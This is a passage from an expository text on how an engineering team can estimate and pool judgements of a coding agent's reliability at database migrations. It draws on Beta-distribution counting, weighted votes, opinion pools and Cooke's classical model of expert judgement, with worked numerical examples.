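A badly designed reward can undo this. Suppose the team gives a bonus for any score below 0.02 on the next migration. An engineer who honestly reports 80% can't get the bonus, because the best possible score is 0.04, but reporting 90% would score 0.01 if the migration succeeds. The engineer therefore has a reason to exaggerate. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, makes the same point about prizes, using his university's football forecasting tournaments as an example. When he was leading with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. He concludes that a reward should be proportional to the score, and that players should submit all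 their forecasts in advance.

Scores from different sets of cases are not comparable either. A judge who knew the agent's exact reliability would still average 0.24 on migrations that succeed 60% of the time, but 0.09 on migrations that succeed 90% of the time. If the database engineer gets the hard migrations, she can have the worst score on the team even if she is its best judge. MacKay sees no fair way to correct for this, so the team should compare judges only on migrations that all of them have forecast.

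Even then, a short record is weak evidence of who judges better. If the agent's true reliability is 75%, a judge who always says 90% will outscore one who always says 75% whenever at least 17 of the next 20 migrations succeed, which happens a little more than one time in five.

### Combining cases instead of opinions

Sometimes the team can combine the cases behind people's opinions instead of the opinions themselves. The database engineer saw 6 of 10 migrations succeed. The other four engineers all watched the same 10 other migrations, of which 9 succeeded. Adding up the five reports gives 42 successes in 50, or 84%. But the agent wrote only 20, and counting each migration once gives 15 successes in 20, or 75%.

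The 84% is the same as the plain average of the five opinions because each engineer is reporting on ten cases. A bare percentage doesn't show how many cases it is based on, so with unequal numbers the two figures would differ. If the database engineer had seen 24 of 40 cases succeed, she would still say 60% and the average opinion would still be 84%, but the success rate across the distinct cases would be 33 of 50, or 66%.

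Counts also show how uncertain the estimate is. The standard tool is the *Beta distribution*, a curve over all possible reliabilities from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1, which treats every reliability as equally likely, and each success then adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the expected reliability is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

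*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this as a way of rating traders on sites such as eBay. Seven good transactions and one bad one give a trader 8/10, or 0.8. It combines several people's ratings by adding up everyone's successes and failures, provided nobody's evidence is counted twice. The two ways of counting the migrations show how much that condition matters.

| | All five reports added | Each migration counted once |
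|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 42 and 8 | 15 and 5 |
| α and β | 43 and 9 | 16 and 6 |
| Expected reliability | 83% | 73% |
| Range with 95% probability | 71% to 92% | 53% to 89% |
| Chance that reliability is above 80% | 72% | 23% |

The duplicates raise the estimate and make it look more certain than it is. If the team needs 80% before it drops the second reviewer, the agent probably qualifies based on the first column but probably doesn't based on the second.

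*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (Jøsang, 2007) gives a rule for when to add two observers' counts and when to average them. The counts should be added if the observers watched a process during separate periods, and averaged if they watched it during the same period, even if they interpreted what they saw differently. In the example, the four reports of 9 in 10 average to 9 in 10, and adding the database engineer's 6 in 10 to that gives 15 in 20.

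The reports have to be averaged in one step. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) warns that some methods for combining two sources have no clear meaning for three or more, because the order affects the result. If three engineers each counted nine successes and a fourth counted seven, the average is 8.5. Averaging the reports one after another, with the lowest last, gives 8, because the last report carries half the weight.

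Overlap is often partial. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), which deals with transport systems whose parts report to one another, handles this with a "dependence factor" that discounts repeated agreement within the same group. A team that lists its migrations by number can delete the duplicates instead of estimating such a factor.

The team still needs opinions as well as counts. The database engineer may have noticed that the agent never checks for running transactions, a reason for doubt that ten successful migrations would not reveal. To use this kind of knowledge, the team needs her stated probability and a formula for combining it with the others. Counting each migration once also doesn't help if all four engineers missed the same fault in it.

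### When the answer is two reliabilities

The record's "database migration" category may be too broad. If the database engineer's ten migrations were all hard and her colleagues' ten were all easy, the record should have two categories, with 6 successes in 10 for the hard migrations and 9 in 10 for the easy ones.

No choice of weights can replace keeping the categories apart. Giving the database engineer a weight of *w* and the others 1 − *w* produces a single figure between 60% and 90%. Like the plain average, that figure matches the agent's overall success rate for only one mix of tasks, and with any mix it is too high for the hard migrations and too low for the easy ones. If the team requires 80%, an estimate of 84% would let the hard migrations through without a second reviewer, while an estimate of 75% would require a second reviewer even for the easy ones. With separate estimates, the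 team can review the hard migrations and consider merging the easy ones without review.

The general problem is choosing a *reference class*, the group of cases a probability refers to. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases. Someone who says 75% for every migration, in an even mix of the two kinds, is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but their estimates don't help decide which migrations need a reviewer. The paper is mainly theoretical and concerns predictions by people and models, not people's estimates of a model's reliability, but the definition applies to both.

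Splitting leaves fewer cases in each category, so each estimate is less certain. With ten each, the 95% range is 31% to 83% for the hard migrations and 59% to 98% for the easy ones. Those ranges overlap, so the counts alone would not show that the agent is less reliable on one kind. The team has to base the split on what the migrations involve, and it should assign each migration to a category before it knows the result. Otherwise people will tend to call a migration hard because it failed.

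### Discounting old evidence

The Beta update gives a migration from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. The plain model assumes that the probability of success never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), but an agent's reliability can change gradually, for example as the team's database grows more complicated, or suddenly, when the provider replaces the model.

To handle gradual change, Jøsang and Ismail use a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new case, they multiply the existing counts of successes and failures by λ. If λ is 1, every case keeps its full weight, and if it is 0, only the latest case counts. At 0.9, a case from 20 migrations ago has about 12% of the weight of a new one, and the whole record never carries more weight than ten new cases. The team would notice a decline sooner, but its estimate would stay uncertain however long it used the agent.

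Evidence can also go stale when nobody is using the system. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases maintained by many software agents, shrinks both Beta parameters as time passes. Halving the team's α of 16 and β of 6, to 8 and 3, leaves the expected reliability at 73% but widens the 95% range from 53–89% to 44–93%. This seems right for an agent that has sat idle for months, because the team knows less about it now but has no reason to think it got better or worse.

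A new model version is a sudden change, and several studies suggest that evidence about the old version carries over poorly even when the new one is better on average. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how updates affect people working with an AI. Online workers played a game in which an AI teammate labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned four cents and accepting a wrong one cost sixteen. Workers could also do the task themselves for no gain or loss. The AI was right 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted its labels would break even on average. To make money, they had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

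Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. People earned more if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than people whose AI had not improved, because they kept trusting it on objects it used to get right. The game used invented objects so that nobody could be an expert, and it did not test whether a specialist would notice new errors sooner.

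Updates to language models introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, all small by current standards. The newer models were 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. On one set of programming problems, each older model solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. For example, when asked to count the collisions when two lines of *n* cars drive through each other, one older model correctly answered *n*², but its successor answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The older model's confidence poorly predicted which of the programming problems it had solved its successor would fail, so a team can't assume that only correct answers given with low confidence are at risk.

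The same update can also improve results for one way of using a model and worsen them for another. For *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade search results and compared the grades with people's. On one set of searches, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Among much newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with people slightly less often than Gemini 3.6 Flash under the first set of instructions. Grading search results is far from writing migrations, but these findings give the team little reason to assume that a generally better model will be better for its own work.

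After an update, the team can keep all of its old counts, keep a fraction of them (a partial reset) or discard them (a full reset). Suppose it has 15 successes and 5 failures from the old version, and the new version succeeds on 5 of its first 10 migrations. Keeping all the old counts gives an expected reliability of 66%, halving them gives 61%, and a full reset gives 50%. None of these studies shows what fraction to keep. The team might keep most of the evidence after a small fix to the agent's interface, but it should discard nearly all of it after a change of the underlying model.

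The team can avoid much of the guesswork by rerunning the 20 old migrations with the new version, on a copy of the database as it was at the time. Suppose the new version succeeds on 12 of the 15 that the old version got right and 4 of the 5 that it got wrong, for a total of 16. The team can then replace the old counts with the results from these 20 cases. It can also calculate what Bansal and colleagues call a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's successes that the new version repeats, which here is 12/15, or 0.8. The engineers should look at the three new failures even though the total has gone up, because their experience with the old version will now mislead them on those migrations.

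### Cases that never reach the record

All these calculations assume that the recorded cases are a fair sample of the work the team wants to know about. People's memories aren't a fair sample, because people tend to remember failures better than successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 36 of 40 migrations, and an engineer remembers all four failures but only half of the successes. She will recall 18 successes in 22 migrations and estimate a success rate of 82% instead of 90%. Written reports can instead make the agent look too reliable. Jøsang and Ismail note that users of trading sites often don't bother to leave feedback, and that negative feedback is especially hard to obtain. If the engineers reported every success but only half of the failures, the record would show 36 successes in 38 migrations, or 95%. The team can avoid both problems by automatically logging every migration, provided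 that someone also records the outcome.

A complete log still leaves out the work that nobody gave the agent. An engineer who delegates only the migrations she expects to succeed may see 90% of them succeed. That rate is correct for migrations she would choose to delegate, but it is much weaker evidence about the ones she kept for herself. If the team drops the second reviewer because of her figure, and people then start delegating everything, the success rate could fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

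People who stop using a system, like some of the radiologists in the previous section, also leave gaps in the record. Suppose many engineers each try an agent that succeeds at 75% of migrations. Those who see at least two failures in the first three migrations give up, and the rest continue to twenty. About 16% will give up, with an average success rate of 30%, while those who continue will average 76%. Averaging everyone's individual rates gives 69%, which is too low because engineers who saw three migrations count as much as those who saw twenty. Dividing total successes by total migrations gives 75%.

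Pooling the cases can't correct for selective delegation, because the migrations that engineers didn't delegate are missing from everyone's counts. To learn how the agent does on those, the team has to give it migrations that nobody picked for it. Every month, the team could choose a few migrations of each kind at random, including some from engineers who no longer use the agent, run the agent on a copy of the database, and have someone check the results. The team should log these cases separately, because the difference between their success rate and that of the delegated migrations estimates how much the engineers' choices have inflated the agent's measured success rate.

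## Rules for combining judgements once the weights are given

Once the five engineers have comparable judgements, they need a formula for combining them into one answer. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent succeeds on at least 80% of migrations. The database engineer estimates 60% and answers no, but her four colleagues estimate 90% and answer yes, so a simple majority would approve the agent.

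### When a majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and each judge independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is above 50%, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. With *p* at 60%, a majority of five judges is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With *p* at 40%, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

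A majority vote can be accurate even when most voters are guessing. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, describes a variant of the theorem known as the miracle of aggregation, in which a fixed share of voters know the answer and the rest guess at random. The guesses cancel out, so the informed voters decide the result. But he also shows that the theorem depends heavily on evidence of competence. If voters' competences vary independently around an average of 50%, the majority's accuracy almost surely does not approach 100% as the number of voters grows.

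A large team therefore can't rely on its size alone. It needs some reason to think that its members judge the agent more accurately than chance, and the false confidence that Vafa and colleagues describe suggests that this isn't a safe assumption.

### Weighting votes by competence

Condorcet's majority gives every judge one vote. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush asked how a group should decide when its members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Their rule gives each judge a weight of

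*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

the log-odds of that judge's competence. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the conditions under which no other rule makes fewer errors: the judges err independently, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the group knows everyone's competence.

The weight measures how much a verdict should change the odds that the agent is good enough. A judge with competence *p* approves a good agent with probability *p* and mistakenly approves a bad one with probability 1 − *p*. An approval is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the agent is good as if it is bad. This is called a *likelihood ratio*. For an objection the ratio is the other way up. If the judges err independently, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

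ln(odds after the verdicts) = ln(odds before) + approvers' weights − objectors' weights.

If the odds were even beforehand, the first term on the right is zero, and the group should approve when the approvers' total weight is larger than the rejecters'. The rule is optimal because it picks the more likely answer for every possible set of verdicts.

Suppose the database engineer's competence is 0.9 and each colleague's is 0.6. Her weight is 2.20 and theirs are 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so her objection outweighs their four approvals. The weighted vote therefore always matches her judgement and is right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simple majority.

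Her colleagues' votes still affect how sure the team should be. The probability that the agent is good enough is 36% if she objects and they all approve, but about 2% if all five object.

With two specialists, the less competent judges can also change the decision. In an example from Romaniega Sancho, two voters have a competence of 0.9 and three have 0.6. Following one specialist gives the right answer 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the specialists when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

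The most competent of the five engineers outweighs her four colleagues combined only if her competence is above about 83.5%. At 80%, her weight would be 1.39, and the four could overrule her by voting together. The team would need a long record of her verdicts to tell 80% from 90%.

A judge with 50% competence gets a weight of zero, and one with lower competence gets a negative weight, so the rule counts their approval as an objection. This is mathematically correct but hard to justify to others. Romaniega Sancho avoids the problem by studying weights that never fall below one, so nobody loses their vote.

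The formula also assumes that a judge is equally good at recognising good and bad agents. Someone who approves 95% of good agents but also 60% of bad ones should have two weights, one for approvals and one for objections. They are only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, times as likely to approve a good agent as a bad one, so their approval gets a weight of 0.46. They are 0.40/0.05, or 8, times as likely to object to a bad agent as a good one, so their objection gets a weight of 2.08. If the four generalists are like this, the team should take an objection from one of them much more seriously than an approval.

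### Unequal costs and prior odds

The team may think it worse to trust a bad agent than to go on reviewing a good one. If wrongly approving is *C* times as bad as wrongly rejecting, approval has the lower expected loss only when the odds that the agent is good exceed *C* to 1. The approvers' total weight then has to exceed the objectors' by more than ln *C*. Prior odds also shift this threshold. If only one in four comparable agents has been good enough, the prior odds are 1 to 3, and the required margin rises by ln 3.

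| Situation | Lead needed to approve | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Even prior odds, equal costs | 0 | The database engineer |
| Prior odds of 1 to 3 | 1.10 | She and at least one colleague |
| Wrong approval costs ten times as much | 2.30 | She and at least three colleagues |
| Both | 3.40 | All five |

Berend and Kontorovich consider the assumption of even prior odds harmless, because a group can easily estimate the true odds from data. That is reasonable for a question that comes up hundreds of times. But a team that has assessed only three agents has little data for that estimate, and its choice of prior odds could decide the vote.

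### How accurate a weighted vote can be

Berend and Kontorovich also measure how much competence a group has in total. They call the measure the *committee potential*:

Φ = Σ (*p* − ½) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where the sum runs over all the judges. The database engineer contributes 0.4 × 2.20, or 0.88, and each colleague contributes 0.1 × 0.41, or 0.04, for a total of 1.04. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the optimal rule's probability of error is at most

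e^(−Φ/2)

and at least

3/(4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]).

For the five engineers, these bounds put the error between 0.2% and 59%. The team already knows the error is 10%, so the bounds don't help a group this small. They are more useful for estimating how many judges are needed to make errors rare. The upper bound guarantees an error below 5% when the potential is about 6, which takes seven judges with a competence of 0.9 or 148 with a competence of 0.6. This overstates the number needed, since a majority of just three judges with a competence of 0.9 is right 97% of the time.

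The potential does not determine the error exactly. Twenty-one judges who are each right 60% of the time have a combined potential of 0.85, almost the same as the database engineer's alone, but their majority is right about 83% of the time and she is right 90%. Berend and Kontorovich leave open whether any function of the potential could give the error to within a constant factor.

### Pooling probabilities

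If the judges have given probabilities, the team can keep the detail that a vote discards by using an opinion pool. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*.

A *logarithmic pool* is a weighted average of their log-odds, which the team then converts back into a probability:

ln(pooled odds) = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)).

Here *pᵢ* is a judge's estimate for the agent, not the judge's competence. In both pools the weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose the database engineer has a weight of 0.6 and each of the four colleagues has a weight of 0.1. The linear pool gives 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90%, or 72%. For the logarithmic pool, the weighted average of the log-odds is 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 2.20, or 1.12, which converts to about 75%. The plain average is 84%. If the requirement were 80%, the agent would pass under the plain average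 but fail under both weighted pools.

The logarithmic pool is higher than the linear one here because log-odds change faster near 100%, so confident estimates have more influence. The effect is larger for rare failures. If one engineer puts the failure rate at 10% and another at 0.1%, a linear pool with equal weights gives about 5%, and a logarithmic one gives about 1%.

Which figure is better depends on why the engineers disagree. If they are describing different halves of the agent's work, the overall failure rate is about 5%. If they are describing the same work, and the more confident engineer has good evidence for such a low figure, 1% may be closer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming accurate beliefs from limited information, gives an extreme example of the second case. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looked under the first bed, another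 looked under the second, and neither saw anything. A linear pool gives the third bed a probability of about 50%, while a logarithmic pool gives it about 95%.

The logarithmic pool can also be too sensitive to low probabilities. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, any judge with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. If one of the four colleagues changed their answer from 90% to 0%, the linear pool would fall from 72% to 63%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to zero. The team can prevent this by accepting only answers between, say, 1% and 99%.

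The evidence about which pool is more accurate comes from forecasting, not from people judging AI. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, logarithmic pools have typically done better than linear ones on real forecasts, but plain linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods because those overfit past data. A team with only twenty migrations has very little data, so it faces the same risk.

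### Why pool weights are not voting weights

In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), a pool weight represents an expert's quality relative to the others, and the weights must add up to 1. A voting weight depends only on the judge's own competence and has no upper limit. Doubling all the weights changes the answer in a pool but not in an ordinary weighted vote, where only the sign of the total matters.

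If the team used 2.20 and 0.41 as weights in a logarithmic pool, it would get a reliability of almost 99%, although nobody said more than 90%. Dividing the voting weights by their total gives the database engineer 0.58 and each colleague 0.11, which happens to be close to the pool weights above, but the Nitzan-Paroush result doesn't justify using them in a pool. It concerns how often someone's verdict is right, which is the only indication of how strong a bare "yes" is. A probability already expresses how strong the judge thinks the evidence is, so the weight should depend on how well calibrated the judge is and how much of that evidence the others share.

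### Pushing the pooled probability away from 50%

An average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, even when the combined evidence behind them supports a more extreme probability. *Extremising* corrects for this by moving the pooled probability towards 0% or 100%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows when a combined estimate should be more extreme than the individual ones, using a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip of it come up heads and says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it is 4/5. The two forecasters' estimates are the same in both cases,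 so no formula can find the right answer from those estimates alone.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives weights for the cases in between. For *N* equally good, calibrated judges starting from even odds, each judge's weight in the logarithmic pool should be

1/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their estimates once the outcome is taken into account. Suppose all five engineers say there is a 2/3 chance that the agent meets the team's standard. If their evidence is independent (*ρ* = 0), each gets a weight of 1 and the pooled probability is 97%. If *ρ* is 0.5, the weights are 1/3 each and the answer is 76%. If the engineers are all repeating the same evidence (*ρ* = 1), the weights are 1/5 each and the answer stays at 67%.

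Misjudging the correlation between experts can make the combined judgement much worse. In Kahn's tests with simulated experts, giving everyone a weight of 1 worked as well as the best method when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Plain averages did badly with independent experts but matched the best method once the correlation reached 0.5. A team that doesn't know how much evidence its members share therefore risks less by averaging.

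Extremising has worked well in forecasting. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used data from more than 1,300 experts to test a method with one adjustable number. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that doubling the average log-odds worked well in that research. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average of differing forecasts always needs extremising, because averaging does not pool the forecasters' information.

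The argument for making the pooled figure more extreme assumes that forecasters use their own information correctly. An engineer who says 90% because she misses most bad migrations is already overconfident, and pushing the pooled figure higher makes the error worse. In Kahn's model, an overconfident expert gets less weight for this reason.

The starting point of the push also matters. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that it should be the usual frequency of the event, not 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. Suppose the engineers are forecasting whether one particular migration will succeed, and 95% of similar ones do. An equally weighted logarithmic pool of their estimates gives 86%, which is below the usual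 rate. Doubling the distance from 50% in log-odds raises the estimate to 97.5%, above the usual rate, whereas doubling the distance from 95% lowers it to 68%.

### Why a reliability estimate needs less extremising

Enough flips would make an observer almost certain whether the coin from the basket has two heads, but an agent's reliability is a rate, so even someone who knew it exactly could not be sure how the next migration would go. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* includes a closer example, in which a coin may have any probability of landing heads, all equally likely, and the experts forecast its next flip. If two experts each see a different flip land heads, each says 2/3, but the right combined answer is 3/4, not 4/5.

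For the agent, the correction can be very small. Suppose the five engineers had each watched ten different migrations, with the same results as before: 6 successes for the database engineer and 9 for each colleague. If they all started by assuming that every reliability is equally likely, the database engineer would estimate 7/12 and each colleague 10/12, for an average of 78%. Each estimate includes the same starting assumption, which pulls it towards 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues give a formula that removes the repeated copies of this assumption. It raises the answer to 83%, the same as a single Beta update on all 50 migrations. If the engineers had instead reported their raw success rates, which contain no starting assumption, the average would be 84% without any correction.

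Doubling the log-odds of the logarithmic pool would instead put the agent's reliability at 97.5%. This implies about one failure in 40, but the agent had failed 8 times in 50.

Shared evidence can even require moving the average towards 50%. In another example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, adapted here to migrations, two engineers each see two migrations, one of them in common. One engineer saw two successes and estimates 75%, while the other saw a success and a failure and estimates 50%. The average is 62.5%. The shared migration must have been a success, so between them they saw two successes and one failure, which gives 60%. Averaging counted the shared success twice, and extremising the average would have moved it further from 60%.

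It is therefore sensible not to extremise estimates of the agent's reliability. The team might extremise a forecast about a particular migration if the engineers have separate reasons for their views, for example if one knows the data and another has read the script.

### Using the median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. For 60%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 90%, it is 90%. Its main advantage is that one extreme answer can't move it far. The table shows what happens with equal weights if one of the four colleagues changes their answer.

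| That colleague's answer | Plain average | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| 1% | 66% | 62% | 90% |
| 0% | 66% | 0% | 90% |

The median also avoids a distortion that *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so when the right answer is close to 100%, random errors have more room to go down than up, and they pull the average towards 50%. If five engineers should all say 97% but instead say 80%, 90%, 97%, 98% and 99%, their average is about 93%. The median is still 97%, and an equally weighted logarithmic pool gives about 96%.

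The median limits an outlier's influence whether or not the outlier is right. The database engineer could say 60% or 6%, and the median would be 90% either way. If she is the only one who has noticed that the agent ignores running transactions, the median discards the most useful judgement the team has.

A weighted median gives her more influence. The team puts the answers in order, adds up their weights, and takes the answer at which the sum reaches half the total. With a weight of 0.6, she has more than half the total, so the result is her answer, 60%. But the result can change abruptly. If the colleagues divide the remaining weight equally, the result is 90% when her weight is 0.49 and 60% when it is 0.51. The same change in weight moves the linear pool by less than one percentage point.

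## Setting weights from past accuracy or credentials

If the database engineer's verdicts are right 90% of the time and her four colleagues' are right 60% of the time, her objection outweighs their four approvals. But nobody on the team knows those figures, so the team has to set weights from something it can observe, such as job titles, confidence, the code each person has written or their record of past judgements. Almost all the evidence about these indicators comes from experts forecasting things like food poisoning or melting ice sheets, not from people judging AI.

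### Titles, confidence and code ownership

| Source of weight | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority or title | What an employer has rewarded | A senior engineer may hardly have used the agent |
| Self-rating | How capable a person feels | Confident people may dismiss sound AI work |
| Code authorship and ownership | Who has worked on which code | An author may know the code but misjudge the agent |
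| Scored past judgements | How often, or how closely, a person was right | A short record may reflect luck |

The mathematician Roger Cooke writes in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, that good forecasting does not correlate with citations, status or awards. He gives no figures for this, but some other findings agree with it. Weights based on citation counts have done about as well as equal weights. Cooke and Aspinall (2013) report that in the few studies where experts rated one another, the group's ranking correlated negatively with measured performance.

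These comparisons are among people already chosen as experts, so they don't show that credentials are worthless. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) describes a British study in which experts forecast the course of COVID-19 more accurately than lay people, although the experts also underestimated it. Credentials may therefore help a team decide whom to ask but be a poor guide to how much weight to give each answer.

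Software teams can also set weights from version-control records, which show who changed each line of code and when. Fritz, Ou and colleagues (2010) used such records to fit a formula that predicts how well developers say they know a piece of code. A developer's score rises when they create or change the code and falls when other people change it later. A formula like this could identify the database engineer as the person who knows the migration scripts best.

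A record that an engineer wrote most of the migration scripts is evidence that she knows the code, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's bad migrations she would catch or how many sound ones she would reject. Coding agents also make the record less informative, since an engineer who merges an agent's work after a quick look may appear as its author. Authorship is more useful for deciding who should review a migration, or for setting a starting weight until the team can score reviewers' judgements against outcomes.

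### Cooke's classical model

The best-tested way to turn a track record into weights is Cooke's *classical model*, from the 1980s. The person running the study asks the experts questions whose answers are already known, or soon will be, and weights each expert by how well they do. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, call these *calibration questions*. The experts must not know the answers, and the questions must come from their own field. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) found that performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on professional ones.

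Suppose one question is "How many of the 60 migrations that the agent wrote last spring did we later have to repair?" Each judge answers with three numbers. The judge thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low number, a 50% chance that it is above the middle number (the judge's median), and a 5% chance that it is above the high number. The database engineer might say 2, 6 and 14, while a more confident colleague says 4, 5 and 6.

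The *statistical accuracy* score measures whether the true answers fall where a judge's numbers imply they should. Over many questions, 5% of the answers should fall below the low number, 45% between the low and middle numbers, 45% between the middle and high numbers, and 5% above the high number. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula. If *sᵢ* is the share of answers that actually fell in each of the four ranges, *pᵢ* is the expected share and *n* is the number of questions, the mismatch is

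2*n* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The score is the probability that a perfectly accurate judge would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The formula approximates this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the judge's errors.

The *information* score rewards narrow ranges, because a judge could otherwise do well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every judge's numbers and the true answer, and makes it 20% longer. If those numbers run from 2 to 22 repairs, the interval runs from 0 to 24. The score is

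Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*),

where *rᵢ* is the share of the interval that each of the judge's four ranges takes up. A judge who spread the probability evenly over the whole interval would score zero. The analyst averages this score over all the questions and multiplies it by statistical accuracy to get a combined score.

The table shows the result for ten questions, assuming that both judges' average information matches their answers to the question about repairs.

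| | Database engineer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| Combined score | 0.37 | 0.012 |
| Share of the weight | 97% | 3% |

The colleague's ranges are far more informative, but half of the true answers fall outside them, when only one in ten should. Statistical accuracy varies much more between people than information does, so accuracy mostly determines the weights.

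Judges whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined judgement the best score. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude the colleague. Colson and Cooke explain that the cut-off also makes the score proper in the long run, meaning that judges score best by saying what they believe.

The last step is to combine the judges' answers to the questions the team cares about, such as how many of the next 40 migrations will succeed. The model takes a weighted average of the judges' probability distributions, not of their three numbers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) show why in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their numbers gives a range of 5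 to 6, which neither believes. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities.

An example from a study of food poisoning shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533. The median of their equally weighted distributions was 286, with a 90% range from 1 to 4,769. With performance weights, the median was 230 and the range 60 to 350.

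### Building the questions from an agent's past work

A team that has logged its agent's work can write calibration questions cheaply. Someone who won't be a judge goes through the log and picks questions with countable answers, for example:

- Of the 60 migrations the agent wrote last spring, how many did we repair within a month?
- Of the 35 that added a column, how many passed every test on the first run?
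- How many minutes did the slowest successful migration take in production?
- Of the 20 that the last version got right, how many did the new version also get right?

Ten questions is the usual number, used in 21 of the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analysed. The questions should concern the same kind of task as the decision. They should also come from separate batches of work, because the accuracy score assumes independent answers and one bad week could otherwise affect several questions. Judges shouldn't answer questions about work they reviewed themselves, since they may remember what happened.

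The team could instead use the Brier score to score the probabilities that judges have already given for individual migrations. Nane and Cooke object that the Brier score can favour a badly calibrated judge. In their example, two forecasters each sort 1,000 days into ten equal groups by chance of rain, from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in every group. For the second, it rains on 1% of days in each of the five lower groups and 99% in each of the five higher groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the first forecaster scores 0.17 and the second scores 0.09.

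But an engineering team should probably prefer the second forecaster, who almost always knows whether it will rain. This forecaster's probabilities are too cautious, but the team can correct them once it has seen enough outcomes. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable way to weight judges who predict which migrations will fail. The classical model works better when the team needs to know whether it can trust people's ranges for an overall success rate.

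### How performance weights have done in tests

Colson and Cooke tested the classical model on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts who answered between 7 and 17 calibration questions. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one study. This is an easy test, because weights that fit the luck in a set of answers will do well on those answers.

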